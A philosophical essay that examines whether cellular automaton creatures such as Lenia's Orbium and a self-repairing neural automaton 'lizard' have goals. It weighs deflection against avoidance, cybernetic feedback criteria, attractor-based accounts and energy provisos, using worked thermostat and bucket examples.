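Their account requires that the attractor have a neutral direction and that disturbances be able to move the system along it. When both hold, the system can recover the variables that its survival depends on and leave the others changed. To avoid danger, a creature also needs its parts arranged so that those that respond by turning are ahead of those that cannot survive a hit. S1s meets the first requirement, since its heading is as free as the Orbium's, but its disturbances rarely lead to a turn that it survives.

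The idea explains how the same process can both repair a creature and redirect it. The creature is still much like a ball in a level gutter, which also has a neutral direction. If the sides of the gutter have slanting grooves, a ball pushed up the side will return to its original height but at a point further along, which depends on the push. The grooved gutter meets both requirements, yet we wouldn't be tempted to describe it in terms of goals.

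### Avoidance or deflection

A rubber ball thrown at a wall flattens, regains its shape and bounces off in a new direction. The harder it hits, the more it distorts. An egg thrown at the same wall does not recover. We could say the ball turned away and survived, but hardly that it avoided the wall. Chan described collisions between Orbiums in similar terms, with outcomes including "deflection", "reflection", absorption, annihilation and fusion.

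The Orbium begins to turn before an occluded region covers any part of its body, which the ball can't do. This isn't enough to show that the Orbium has a goal, because a magnet sliding towards the like pole of another magnet also changes course before they touch.

Avoidance seems to require that a creature turns because turning leads away from harm. An avoider would at least tend to respond differently if safety lay in the other direction. Deflection requires only that the disturbance pushes the creature one way rather than another. Cool and colleagues come close to granting that their creatures are deflected when they write that turning away from a region, rather than towards it, is a fixed property of each creature that "could have been otherwise".

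Several findings fit avoidance and deflection equally well. The largest turns come from points next to the fatal zones. A creature avoiding danger would respond most strongly where the danger was greatest. The same pattern would appear if the creature were only being deflected, since the hardest push would turn it most and be most likely to break it. K6s, which turns weakly and has no fatal points, also fits both explanations, because it may have nothing to avoid or may not be pushed hard enough to turn sharply or break.

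The plotted paths through the ten environments also over-represent creatures that turn away from danger, because a creature that turned towards a dangerous region would soon die and leave only a short path. The tests with single 3 by 3 occlusions are better evidence, because a wrong turn there doesn't lead into a large hidden region. In these tests, all four creatures generally turned away from the occluded side. If each had been equally likely to turn either way, this would have happened one time in 16, so the result suggests a general tendency but does not establish one.

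Further controls could separate the possibilities:

- Someone could test hundreds of creatures that nobody had chosen for their behaviour and count how many turn towards an occlusion on one side. If about half did, the agreement among these four would be luck. If nearly all turned away, the cause would probably lie in how the averaging works, and it would apply to creatures whether or not turning helped them. For Beer's glider, the complete list of reactions would allow an exact count.
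- Because heading is neutral, an experimenter can rotate a creature by hand without harming it. After each encounter, the program could reverse the turn, so that a creature that had swung 40 degrees left would continue 40 degrees to the right. A large fall in survival would show that the direction of the turn keeps the creature alive. A small fall would show that it survives mainly by being tough, as K6s may do.
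- The most direct test would separate the disturbance from the danger. Some regions could disturb the creature strongly but do no lasting harm, while others gave only a faint early disturbance and then killed it. If the size of the turn followed the danger, that would count towards avoidance. If it followed the strength of the disturbance, deflection would be the better word.

The last test is demanding, and real animals sometimes fail similar ones. Moths circle lamps, but biologists still say that moths navigate, partly because their responses have a history of generally helping them. Cool and colleagues' creatures have no such history, but other Lenia creatures have something like one.

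### Rules selected for surviving obstacles

Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search*, searched for rules whose creatures could travel through a field of obstacles. Their version of Lenia has two layers. One holds the obstacles, discs that wipe out any part of a creature on the cells they cover. The creature lives in the other layer, where ten kernels and growth functions act together. The search had to find a starting patch of 40 by 40 cells and the 132 numbers that define the kernels and growth functions, 130 of which it adjusted by training.

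Random numbers almost never produce a moving creature, so the team combined three techniques. The search began with 40 random rules and starting patches. Each of the next 120 rounds went as follows:

1. The program chose a target position on the grid.
2. It looked through its records for the rule whose pattern had ended up nearest to that position, and in four rounds out of five it also changed some of the numbers at random.
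3. It ran the pattern for 50 steps among randomly placed obstacles and compared the result with a disc at the target position. Gradient descent, the method that also trained the lizard, then adjusted the numbers to reduce the difference. The program repeated this 15 or 125 times.
4. It tested the new rule on 20 arrangements of obstacles and recorded where the pattern ended up.

Gradient descent works only if the pattern already gets fairly close to the target, because otherwise a small change in the rule's parameters doesn't change the score. Diversity search solves this by aiming at many different positions, which builds up a stock of rules to start from. Most targets are a little beyond the positions already reached, and this creates a curriculum. Only the right half of the grid had obstacles. The search therefore found patterns that held together, then patterns that travelled, and finally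 patterns that could travel while obstacles damaged them.

The team ran the search ten times, which gave 1,600 rules. Of these, 486 produced moving creatures that held together. The team then tested each creature in 50 runs of 2,000 steps with 24 obstacles, one directly in its path, and 261 survived at least 95% of their runs. A random search using the same amount of computing tried 117,000 rules and found 30 moving creatures, 20 of which passed the same test.

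The study's preprint, Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues' *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* (2024), breaks these totals down. Two of the ten searches produced 183 of the 261 robust creatures, and one search produced none. The preprint also compares the average survival rates of the ten best creatures from the trained group with those of the ten best from random search and from Chan's earlier collections. The best creatures were the ones that moved fastest among obstacles, out of those that scored above 95% on the obstacle test.

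| Test | Trained | Random search | Earlier collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 fixed obstacles | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 48 fixed obstacles | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Obstacles moving 1 cell per step | 97% | 42% | 2% |
| Obstacles moving 2 cells per step | 71% | 13% | 0% |
| Heavy noise in every update | 32% | 44% | 70% |

The near-ties on fixed obstacles are expected, because all the creatures in the table had already passed a test of that kind. But even in the full counts, about 54% of the trained moving creatures passed the obstacle test, against 67% of those from random search, although 30 creatures is a small sample. Selection made moving creatures far more common and faster, but it did not clearly make them more likely to survive fixed obstacles. The trained creatures did better against moving obstacles, which no creature had met in training, but the older creatures coped best with heavy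 noise.

### What "sensorimotor agency" means here

Hamon and colleagues say a system has sensorimotor agency if it forms its own body, maintains itself as a distinct individual and behaves functionally towards its environment. In practice, a creature qualifies if it holds together, moves and survives at least 95% of the obstacle runs.

The test does not measure sensing or steering separately from survival. A creature that regrew after an obstacle cut into it would pass as easily as one that swerved. These creatures can't swerve before contact, because an obstacle affects only the cells it covers. They can detect it only through the damage it does, which Hamon and colleagues compare to touch. The Orbium among occluded regions appears to avoid obstacles more than the creatures found by searching for survival do, but only because the occlusions act from further away.

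In a control without obstacles, Hamon and colleagues erased part of a creature by hand. It rebuilt its body and changed direction, so damage alone was enough to cause a turn. They interpret this as "morphological computation", meaning that the body's reorganisation plays the role that a central controller would play in a robot. A sceptic can accept this description and still call the turn a deflection, since a rubber ball also changes course by deforming.

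### Whether selection changes the answer

Selection adds an explanation that is missing for Cool and colleagues' creatures. An Orbium turns away from an occluded region instead of towards it only because its rule works out that way. A trained creature also behaves as it does because the search kept and improved rules whose creatures came through the obstacles in good shape, and passed over many whose creatures did not.

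An experiment in Hamon and colleagues' preprint supports this answer. When they repeated the search with no obstacles in training, the resulting creatures were faster but survived far less well among obstacles, especially moving ones. These creatures also did worse than obstacle-trained creatures of the same speed, so speed alone cannot explain the difference, and training with obstacles shaped how the creatures respond to damage.

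It is less clear that training shaped the creatures to avoid obstacles. The score rewarded a compact body at a distant position after 50 steps. A creature could achieve that by turning away from an obstacle or by regrowing quickly on the far side. So even if selection produced a creature's response to obstacles, it may have selected for something other than avoidance.

The 20 robust creatures from random search are a harder case, because nobody adjusted their rules for survival and the obstacle test only picked them out afterwards. If one of them had the same rule as a trained creature, the two would behave identically in every situation. Anyone who thinks selection turns deflection into avoidance would still have to say that only the trained one avoids obstacles. Many philosophers of biology accept a conclusion of this kind, because they hold that a trait's function depends on its history.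 On that view, no experiment on a running creature can settle whether it avoids anything, because that depends on how its rule came about. On the opposing view, the two creatures must be described the same way, and selection matters only because it makes such creatures easier to find.

Whether a creature approaches or retreats depends on how the thing it meets acts on its cells. Hamon and colleagues showed this by adding a new kind of element to the grid, with an extra rule for how it affects a creature. They tried random versions of this rule and picked ones that drew the creature in. They could then lead a creature around by moving the element, although the creature gained nothing from following it and the added rule sometimes made the creature explode or die. The creature's own rule had not changed, and it went back to its normal behaviour when they removed the element.

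A version of this experiment could test whether selection can set which way a creature turns. One search would use obstacles that damage creatures, as before. Another would use obstacles that disturb a creature in the same way on contact but carry it towards the target if it stays close. If the second search produced creatures that turned towards obstacles, the direction would depend on what had helped in training. If they still turned away, the direction would come from how Lenia bodies respond to damage, not from selection.

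## Feedback and error correction as the mark of a goal

An engineer who wanted to know whether a torpedo was guided or drifting would look for the signal that guides it. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) built a general account of purpose on this idea and became an early statement of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. The paper calls behaviour teleological when it is "controlled by the error of the reaction", meaning the gap between an object's present state and the state it is heading for. By this standard, the lizard and the Orbium have goals only if something in them responds to such a gap.

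### From the clock to the torpedo

The 1943 paper classifies behaviour in stages. In active behaviour, the object supplies the energy for what it does. In passive behaviour, such as the flight of a thrown stone, the energy comes from outside. The ball in the bowl is ruled out at this stage because whoever pushed it up the side supplied the energy for its return. This distinction doesn't involve error, and it doesn't help with the lizard or the Orbium because their programs don't track energy.

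Active behaviour counts as purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed at some final condition. A clock runs in an orderly way without heading for any such condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but someone can also fire it at random, so the purpose isn't built into the gun as it is into a target-seeking torpedo.

In positive feedback, part of a system's output returns and reinforces its input. In negative feedback, signals from the goal restrain outputs that would otherwise overshoot it. Rosenblueth and colleagues think all purposeful behaviour needs signals from the goal at some point, but they reserve "teleological" for actions that these signals keep correcting while they are under way. A machine that follows a moving light, steering by the light's direction and strength, corrects itself continuously, whereas a snake's strike at a frog is probably too quick to be corrected.

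A system guided by its errors can still fail to reach its goal. If the light-following machine turns too far, it receives a stronger signal to turn back, overshoots again, and may swing more and more widely until it misses the light. The paper compares this to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand shakes more and more as it brings a glass of water to the mouth.

The final stage distinguishes prediction from following. An amoeba heads for where a source is now, while a cat runs to where the mouse will be. *A Matter of Time* (2026) makes the related point that a system can compensate for disturbances and return to its attractor without being able to anticipate. Nothing in the repair experiments suggests that the lizard anticipates wounds, so it could have at most the amoeba's kind of feedback.

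Rosenblueth and colleagues set out to study only an object's inputs and outputs, not its inner workings. This is a weakness in their method because, as the cart on the rail showed, watching from outside may not reveal whether a signal controls an action. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, restated negative feedback to mean that the effects of an object's behaviour indirectly act back on the object and oppose what it is doing. That nearly fits the ball in the bowl, which rolls up the far side until the slope turns it back.

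In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that Taylor objected to almost everything in their earlier paper. They may have been willing to count simple cases as goal-directed. Tugby (2024), in *Teleology*, notes that their reply seems to accept a magnetic compass as goal-directed. A compass needle swings back to north much as a pendulum swings back to its lowest point.

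### Keeping the ball out

Later philosophers wanted a condition that would exclude such cases. *A Sharper Image* (2020) recounts that Gerd Sommerhoff treated goal-directedness as an objective property that observers can establish by watching a system over time, without assuming any hidden mental states. Nagel's extra condition, which Okasha found obscure, draws on Sommerhoff's work. It requires that the variables controlling the system can vary independently of one another, and in particular of the disturbance they offset.

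Nagel's example is the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. Two weighted arms spin with the engine, and as the engine speeds up, they swing outwards and reduce the supply of steam. No law of nature ties the spread of the arms to the engine's speed. They match only because of how someone built the machine, and if someone disconnects the governor, any spread can occur with any speed. For the ball in the bowl, by contrast, the laws of mechanics fix the restoring force as soon as the ball has a position.

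Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, shows how hard it is to state this condition properly:

- Perhaps at least two independent variables must affect the system. But then a pendulum hanging from a rubber band qualifies, because temperature changes the band's length and gravity doesn't determine the temperature.
- Perhaps there must be two independent restoring forces. A steel pendulum swinging above a magnet has those.
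- Perhaps the disturbing and restoring forces must be independent of each other. That excludes the ball, but it also excludes a working kidney, which removes more water from the blood when its owner drinks more.

Nagel's final version makes an exception for any match that the system itself brings about. Bedau replies that if the bowl is shattered, the ball no longer returns, so the bowl's structure, and not the laws of nature alone, must have been producing the match in that case too.

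But disconnecting the governor leaves the engine with a working steam valve, which an operator can open and close by hand, while shattering the bowl leaves nothing to push the ball back. The engine has separate parts for measuring and acting, so we can remove the measurement and keep the action, whereas the bowl's slope does both. The same test excludes Bedau's pendulums, because no part of them measures where the weight is. Bedau instead concludes that no structural condition will work and that goal-directed behaviour must be of value to something.

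Tugby also mentions the option of accepting that the ball is goal-directed to a very small degree. The ball returns to the bottom after any push that leaves it inside the bowl, while a homing missile can overcome far more disturbances. This would fit the single scale that Cool and colleagues propose. But the scale would measure how many disturbances a system can overcome by any means, so feedback would no longer be the mark of a goal.

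### Missing goals and surplus goals

Scientists can search for a chemical element that turns out not to exist. No signal from the element can have guided them, so their search is hard to explain if pursuing a goal requires feedback in the sense of signals from that goal.

Defining a goal by what a system would do in other circumstances can give the system too many goals or too few. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, discusses the philosopher Israel Scheffler's example of a cat crouching at an empty mousehole. The cat would chase a mouse if one came out, which suggests that it is after a mouse. But it would also go for a bowl of cream if one appeared, so the definition makes cream a goal too. Now suppose the cat's owner would have brought out some salmon just as the mouse emerged. The cat would have ignored the mouse, so the definition implies that it was not after a mouse,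 although it had been waiting for one. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) generalises the worry about surplus goals, arguing that any system with outputs can be understood as if it had a goal.

A different reply, which Tugby traces to Frederick Adams and others, is that the signals come from something inside the system that represents the goal, such as the position of a thermostat's dial. Critics object that a thermostat is too simple to represent anything. But we can drop the word "represent" and keep the useful idea that some component sets the value the measurement is compared with. *Top-Down Causation by Information Control* (2007) treats such a comparator as essential to feedback control, because without one "the controller could not recognize whether it had succeeded". It can be simple. In a flush toilet, the first example of a feedback device in *The Things We Do*, the length and angle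 of the float's arm set the level at which the water stops.

Self-repair is less vulnerable to the problem of missing goals, because the goal would be a state of the pattern itself and not a separate object that could be absent. It is harder to tell which of several possible goals the pattern has. The gecko that grew back green, for example, succeeded by some standards and failed by others. If the gecko had a comparator, we could identify its own standard by checking which variable the comparator measured and what value it compared the measurement with.

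### A thermostat and a warm hall

A worked example shows how to look for one. Let T be the temperature of a room in degrees Celsius, T_out the temperature outdoors, and t the time in hours:

dT/dt = 0.1(T_out − T) + 0.9(20 − T)

The first term describes heat leaking through the walls. The second describes a thermostat with a set point of 20 degrees, which heats the room by 0.9 degrees per hour for each degree below the set point and cools it at the same rate for each degree above.

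When it is 0°C outdoors, the room settles at 18, where it loses and gains 1.8 degrees per hour. When it is 10°C outdoors, it settles at 19. The thermostat never gets the room to its set point of 20 unless it is already 20 outdoors. So the attractor and the set point are different temperatures, and if the attractor were the goal, the goal would change with the outdoor temperature.

With T_out = 0, the equation simplifies to:

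dT/dt = 18 − T

This is the same equation as for the ball in syrup, except that distance is measured from 18 and the rate is 1 instead of 0.5. If an open window cools the room to 8 degrees and someone then shuts it, the room is at 14.3 degrees after one hour, 16.6 after two and 17.5 after three. A ball 10 cm from the bottom of a suitable bowl closes its gap in the same proportions, so the path of return again does not show which system has the sensor.

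Watching the room in different weather would rule out a bowl whose bottom stays at 18, but it would not distinguish the room from a certain kind of room with no heater. This second room has a thick outside wall and shares a thin wall with a large hall that stays at 20 degrees. Heat passes through the thin wall nine times as easily as through the thick one. The second room can obey the same equation term by term, so it also settles at 18 or 19 depending on the weather. To tell the two rooms apart, we have to interfere with their parts.

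| Intervention | Room with thermostat | Room beside the hall |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoors warms from 0 to 10°C | Settles at 19 | Settles at 19 |
| Sensor sticks at 18, then outdoors warms to 10°C | Settles at 28 | Has no sensor |
| Sensor reads 1 degree too high, 0°C outdoors | Settles at 17.1 | Has no sensor |
| Set point moves from 20 to 22, 0°C outdoors | Settles at 19.8 | Has no dial, so the whole hall would have to warm up |

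With the sensor stuck at 18°C and 0°C outdoors, the heater supplies a constant 1.8 degrees per hour, and a room that has cooled to 8°C still returns to 18°C. The return takes ten times as long as with a working sensor, because only the leak through the walls brings the room back. A system can therefore return to its earlier state without any feedback. However, the room loses its protection against a change of load, so ten degrees of warming outdoors raises its temperature by ten degrees instead of one.

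The most revealing intervention is to give the system a false reading. A small lamp beside the sensor makes the room colder, because the heater responds to the reading and not to the room's actual temperature. A false reading can misdirect a system that responds to a measured error, but not the ball, whose motion depends directly on its actual position.

### Looking for the sensor

Measuring and acting seem easy to separate in a neural cellular automaton. The program first computes each cell's perception, then the network turns this into changes. An experimenter could freeze the perception and leave the network running, as if a sensor had stuck.

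But a program that simulates a ball also separates reading the position from acting on it. At each step it looks up the ball's position x, computes −0.5x and moves the ball accordingly. Freezing the looked-up value would send the simulated ball off at constant speed, but that wouldn't show that real balls have sensors. The separation comes from the way a computer runs the model. The test needs a measuring part in the pattern itself, such as a region or channel whose loss would leave cells able to grow but unable to grow where something is missing.

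The experiments so far haven't found a sensor, though they were not designed to. When Masumori and colleagues blocked small updates far from a wound, they stopped cells from acting, which is more like disabling the response than cutting off a sensor's signal. They also disturbed each of the lizard's cells separately. Recovery was worse for cells with larger values (a correlation of 0.64) and depended less on how much those values fluctuated (0.33). But the team measured recovery only in the area around the disturbance, so this test could not reveal a cell that served as a sensor for the rest of the body.

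Their analysis of the channels gives no sign of a dedicated sensor either. For each pair of channels in a cell, they estimated how much information the two provide about their own future. The largest share came from the two taken together. Each channel's separate contribution was about half as large, and the information they duplicated was about a tenth the size of the others. This suggests a less neat division of work than one channel carrying the error while the rest build, but these are measures of prediction and cannot show how the rule works.

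A more direct test would be to hold one hidden channel at its healthy values everywhere outside a wound, then repeat this for each of the other channels. If an intact lizard kept its form with a channel held fixed but a wounded one no longer healed, that channel would be a good candidate for a sensor. If holding the channel fixed also destroyed the intact lizard, measuring and maintaining would not be separate functions.

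Lenia's growth function depends on how far the average around a cell is from a fixed number, μ. This difference looks like an error, but μ is not a set point, because the rule does not always push the average towards it. When the average is too low, the cell's value falls, which lowers its neighbours' averages further. A thermostat that worked this way would turn the heating down as the room got colder. When the average is too high, the cell's value also falls, but this corrects the error by reducing the crowding around it. In the terms of the 1943 paper, the rule produces positive feedback in sparse surroundings and negative feedback in crowded ones.

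Like the lamp, Cool and colleagues' occluded regions give nearby Lenia cells a false reading. But the reading is only a local average. No cell or group of cells is known to measure how far the creature's shape has departed from normal, which is the error that would matter if keeping its shape were the goal. In *A history of studies of agency*, Baltieri (2023) maps systems with and without goals, and the label "Lenia?" eventually appears in three places on the map. That uncertainty seems justified.

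### Offsetting a disturbance or forgetting it

Erasing part of the lizard disturbs it only briefly. In one experiment, Masumori and colleagues cut a hole in it every 500 steps for 100 rounds, but the lizard had a long undisturbed interval after each cut. Recovery under these conditions shows that the effects of a disturbance fade once it stops, but not how the lizard would respond to one that continued.

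A steady disturbance could subtract a little from the opacity of every cell in the tail at every step. Even a ball in a bowl should partly resist a disturbance like this. A constant wind holds the ball partway up the side of the bowl, where the slope pushes back as hard as the wind blows. The thermostat's two-degree shortfall results from the same kind of balance.

A better controller removes the shortfall by keeping a running total of past errors. Suppose the heating system adds an extra amount u, which changes according to:

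du/dt = 0.5(20 − T)

The extra heating keeps rising while the room is below 20 and keeps falling while it is above. It can hold steady only at exactly 20, so the room settles there in any weather within the heater's capacity. A steady wind, however, would keep the ball away from the bottom of the bowl, because there is no slope at the bottom to oppose it. If the lizard's tail returned to its normal opacity while the subtraction continued, that would be better evidence of error correction than healed wounds, however many there were.

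The lizard's cells might be capable of it, because each step adds to the values already in the hidden channels, so one of those channels could hold a running total. Masumori and colleagues leave distributed noise and corrupting individual channels to future work. A constant load would be a natural addition.

A Lenia creature does not return to its original heading after being turned, so the effects of a steady disturbance would add up. An Orbium turned one degree to the left every 100 steps would come full circle after 36,000 steps, whereas a ship's autopilot would keep the ship on course.

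The entry on goal-directedness in the Principia Cybernetica Web proposes another way to tell control from stability. A stable system returns to equilibrium by itself, while a goal-directed one must act to maintain a state that would not otherwise be an equilibrium. This works for the heated room, which cools to the outdoor temperature if we switch the heater off. But if we switch off the lizard's update rule, the lizard stays on the screen. Nothing else acts on the cells, so any decay would come from the same rule that keeps the lizard whole, not from a separate process like the room's heat loss.

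### Can a local gradient be an error signal?

The strongest argument that the lizard corrects errors draws on the examples in the 1943 paper. An amoeba follows a source, and a bloodhound follows a trail by the strength of the scent. Neither needs a picture of its destination, so lacking one shouldn't disqualify the lizard. At the edge of a wound, cell values fall off steeply where they normally wouldn't. The network responds by growing new tissue, which removes the unusual gradient, and the growth then stops. In this loop, a deviation produces a signal and the response reduces the deviation.

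The lack of a visible set point isn't decisive either. The speed a Watt governor maintains depends on the weight and length of its arms, and the network's trained parameters could similarly determine which gradients the lizard maintains. Living things may not offer a clearer standard. According to *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon* (2025), the picture of the body as a set of thermostats with set points comes from the cyberneticists, and many physiologists have criticised it as too narrow.

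Masumori and colleagues also found some evidence of error correction inside the lizard. They measured how well a cell's next change can be predicted from its own state and the two gradients it perceives. In an intact lizard, most of the predictive information came from the three in combination. During repair, more of it was duplicated among them. The researchers think the lizard may be switching to an "error-correcting computational mode", in which several signals carry the same information about what needs fixing.

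One objection to this is that a hot metal plate with a cold spot has the same loop as the lizard. Heat flows down the temperature gradient into the spot, which reduces the gradient, and the flow stops when the gradient is gone. The plate might well duplicate information as the lizard does, since a cold spot affects both the temperature at a point and the gradients around it. The ball fits too, because the slope beneath it is a local gradient that shrinks as the ball nears the bottom. If the lizard's gradients count as error signals on these grounds, so do the plate's and the ball's, and the criterion no longer distinguishes the lizard from either of them.

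A gradient is also different from a deviation, since values fall off steeply all along the outline of a healthy lizard. The network grows tissue at a wound but not at the tip of the tail, so its response must depend on how the gradients combine with the other channels. Calling the network's output the error only gives the dynamics another name. The output does average out to almost nothing in a healthy lizard and not in a wounded one, but any rule with a stable resting state produces changes away from that state and none at it. Masumori and colleagues place their results within the theory of attractors and say that robustness comes from the shape of the basin "rather than from explicit error-correction mechanisms".

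The case against is stronger for now, because every feature of the loop that experimenters have shown in the lizard is also present in the plate. In Bessonov and colleagues' model of regeneration, by contrast, each cell stores a value and compares the current signal with it. The lizard's 12 unlabelled channels could still hide something similar, and a version of the lamp test could find it. Researchers would look for a combination of channels that stays near zero throughout a healthy lizard, including at its outline, and rises near a wound, then raise it artificially in an intact lizard. If the lizard grew surplus tissue at that spot, it would be responding to a false reading of its own shape, as the thermostat responded to a false reading of the room.

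## Self-maintenance, energy and whose goal it is

Nobody has found a part of the lizard or the Orbium that measures damage. If a goal is an attractor, as Heylighen argues, neither needs such a part, because the whole system corrects deviations as it moves through its state space.

### From five features to an attractor

Heylighen explains five features of goal-directed behaviour by the way a system approaches an attractor, roughly like this:

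- Equifinality follows because every state in a basin leads to the same attractor.
- Plasticity follows because states spread across the basin lie on different trajectories, so the routes to the end differ.
- Persistence follows because a perturbation that leaves the state inside the basin only moves the system to another trajectory with the same destination.
- Concerted action means that many parts work towards one result. A point in state space describes all the parts at once, so an approach to the attractor is a joint change in all of them, and no part has to direct the others.
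- Negative feedback follows, at least in a loose sense, because deviations around an attractor shrink, whatever makes them shrink.

A system with an attractor therefore has the five features. To conclude that a goal is an attractor, we also have to accept that anything with the five features has a goal. The ball in the bowl is an obvious counterexample, because it has no goal but has at least four of the features. A bowlful of marbles settling against one another arguably has the fifth as well.

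Heylighen requires the attractor to be far from equilibrium in order to exclude cases like a ball rolling back to the bottom of a bowl. Cool and colleagues quote the reason, which is that the ball's return is not "what we would intuitively see as goal-directedness". The ball is excluded because it stays at the bottom without being supplied with anything, whereas a flame at its usual height goes out as soon as the fuel stops.

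The proviso still lets in some very dull systems. Put a bucket under a running tap and fit a porous plug in its base. The tap adds 2 litres per minute and the plug lets out a tenth of the contents per minute, so the volume V in litres obeys

dV/dt = 2 − 0.1V

The water in the bucket settles at 20 litres. If someone scoops out 10 litres, the bucket regains about 6.3 litres in ten minutes. If someone turns off the tap, the bucket empties. It has an attractor that depends on a constant flow, and it seems no more goal-directed than the ball.

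Heylighen's colleagues require more than a flow. *The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, a project description from CLEA, a research centre in Brussels, uses the example of a convection cell, a circular current that forms in a liquid heated from below. The cell is far from equilibrium, but a small drop in the temperature difference may destroy it, so CLEA does not count it as effectively goal-directed. A goal-directed system has to be resilient, which usually means having a large basin. This requirement doesn't exclude the bucket either, because the bucket recovers from any volume and merely settles at 18 litres if the tap slows by a tenth.

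Requiring the system to produce itself might exclude the bucket. In *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021) look for the origin of goals in networks of reactions that maintain themselves. CLEA explains that the reactions in such a network replace whatever they use up and produce only substances already in the network. The bucket makes no water, so it meets this requirement only if we count the tap as part of it. Self-production now seems to matter more than the energy condition.

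### Lenia has no fuel

Cool and colleagues object that the proviso also excludes Lenia, which meets many of the classic criteria but has no obvious energy variable. They worry that the proviso would rule out any system with an unusual or hidden relationship to energy, however rich its behaviour. The electricity used to run Lenia doesn't sustain a creature such as an Orbium in particular, because a program that updates every cell uses about as much on an empty grid.

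This objection may apply more to the proviso's wording than to the idea behind it. CLEA's model is meant to be independent of chemistry and to cover artificial processes such as computer programs. A proponent could try to find Lenia's counterpart of a far-from-equilibrium state instead of excluding Lenia.

Cool and colleagues would rather grade systems by their dynamics. They do not give a formula, but the properties they list include the attractor's number of dimensions, how disturbances move the system along its neutral directions, and the geometry near the edge of the basin.

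The proposal does readmit the ball, since the ball would be on the same scale, though perhaps with a very low score. Bedau reports that Nagel worried "goal-directed" would be superfluous if it applied to nearly every process. A scale avoids this problem if the ball scores far below the Orbium, but it isn't clear that the listed properties ensure this. A ruler pushed across a table can come to rest at any position and angle, so its resting states have three neutral directions, two for position and one for angle. The Orbium's attractor has the same three. A push near one end turns the ruler, so disturbances move it along its neutral directions too. For the ruler to score much lower than the Orbium, they must differ in some other listed property.

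A score based on geometry alone also couldn't distinguish the thermostat's room from the room beside the warm hall, because both followed the same equation and so had identical attractors and basins. Anyone who thinks that only one of those rooms has a goal can't accept any version of the proposal.

### An energy that can rise

One variant of Lenia does have a quantity called energy. Mordvintsev and colleagues introduced Particle Lenia in 2022. It replaces the grid with particles that move freely, and Horibe, Suzuki and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Adaptive Behaviors of Particle Lenia*, studied how its patterns respond to disturbances. Each particle, at position p, moves down the local slope of an energy field E:

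dp/dt = −∇E(p), where E = R − G

R is a repulsion that acts only between particles less than one unit apart. G is highest where the crowding U, which mostly counts particles about four units away, equals a preferred value μ:

G = e^(−(U − μ)²/σ²)

Each particle moves in the direction that lowers its own energy, calculated as if the other particles were still. Its movement can raise their energy, so the total energy can rise.

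Three particles in a row are enough to show this. Suppose neighbours are five units apart, so the two end particles are too far apart to affect each other. In convenient units, each end particle has a crowding of 1.0 from its one neighbour, and the middle particle has 2.0 from its two. Let μ be 1.2 and σ be 0.8. The end particles are not crowded enough, so they move inwards. The middle particle is too crowded, but its neighbours act on it equally from both sides, so it can't move. By the time the end particles reach a crowding of 1.1, the middle one has reached 2.2. Each end particle's energy has fallen by 0.045, but the middle particle's has risen by 0.158, so the total has risen by 0.068.

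Horibe and colleagues saw the same freedom in larger patterns. The "rotor" keeps turning. In the "leaking core", particles keep changing places and the total energy fluctuates. Neither pattern would be possible if total energy had to fall until it reached a minimum.

The rotor has no fuel, whereas a real object that kept turning against friction would need a supply of energy. The "energy" in these equations is therefore a score that guides the particles, not something they use up. Its presence doesn't determine whether a pattern is far from equilibrium.

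Under a looser version of the proviso, whether a pattern has a goal could depend on a movement too small to see, which would be strange. This version would count a pattern if it keeps moving in a way that can't be explained by some quantity steadily decreasing. The rotor would pass and a motionless arrangement would fail. The gecko that Kvalsund and Stovold found circling a loop too small to see would also pass, but an otherwise identical gecko at a true fixed point would fail.

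### Matter that cannot run out

Ordinary Lenia creates and destroys its material at every step. According to *Continuous Game of Life* (2026), when Lenia's gliders interact with something, they readily vanish or explode into a pattern that fills the space. *Flow-Lenia* (2022) changes the rule so that material only moves and the total, called mass, stays constant. Almost all the resulting patterns are localized.

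In one respect, conserving mass takes Lenia further from physics, and so from the proviso, although it seems at first to bring it closer. A flame keeps its shape while material passes through it, and it disappears if the supply fails. A Flow-Lenia creature's material can scatter but can't disappear, so it could never meet the test for death that Cool and colleagues used, in which the cell values add up to almost nothing. The conservation law rules out this kind of death, which an ordinary Lenia creature's own dynamics have to prevent.

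Conservation of mass makes scarcity possible, because one creature can gain mass only if something else loses it. If creatures also leaked mass at every step and had to gather more to replace it, they would depend on a supply, much as a flame or a cell does. That would test the proviso more fairly than either current variant.

### Can a pattern fail?

Babcock and McShea (2022) write that "if the lion always caught the gazelle," it would not have needed to try. Trying implies that failure is possible, which is a problem for anyone who identifies goals with attractors. Bedau points out that, on this view, a faulty goal-directed system would count as directed at the wrong goal, since it persistently returns to the wrong state. If a thermostat's dial jams at 28 degrees, 28 degrees becomes its goal and the thermostat no longer counts as faulty.

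When an obstacle destroys an Orbium, the grid moves from one basin of attraction to another and ends up empty, but it still follows the same rule. Some changes of attractor may not count as losses. Cool and colleagues count a creature that turns into another pattern as not recovered, but CLEA allows an organization to survive by evolving into a new one.

An experiment by Horibe and colleagues shows that choosing between these descriptions can be hard. They let 200 particles settle for 4,000 steps, then stretched the pattern to twice its width and ran it for another 6,000. Across 100 runs, the particles settled into three kinds of arrangement before the stretch, but all converged on the rotor afterwards. Horibe and colleagues treat the ability to settle into several arrangements as a sign of adaptivity, although they acknowledge that their measures of it need a better definition. Most people,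 however, would say that a ring that turned into a rotor had failed to repair itself.

The organizational view tries to find a standard in the system itself. It builds on autopoiesis, Maturana and Varela's term for a network of processes that keeps producing its own parts and boundary. Such a network is precarious if its processes would run down once the network stopped renewing them. Some conditions help a precarious system continue and others threaten it, whether or not anyone is watching. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, ground the norms of behaviour in this self-maintenance. They still describe goals as temporary attractors in an organism's sensing and moving, but these attractors are goals because they belong to a web of means and ends that keeps the whole going.

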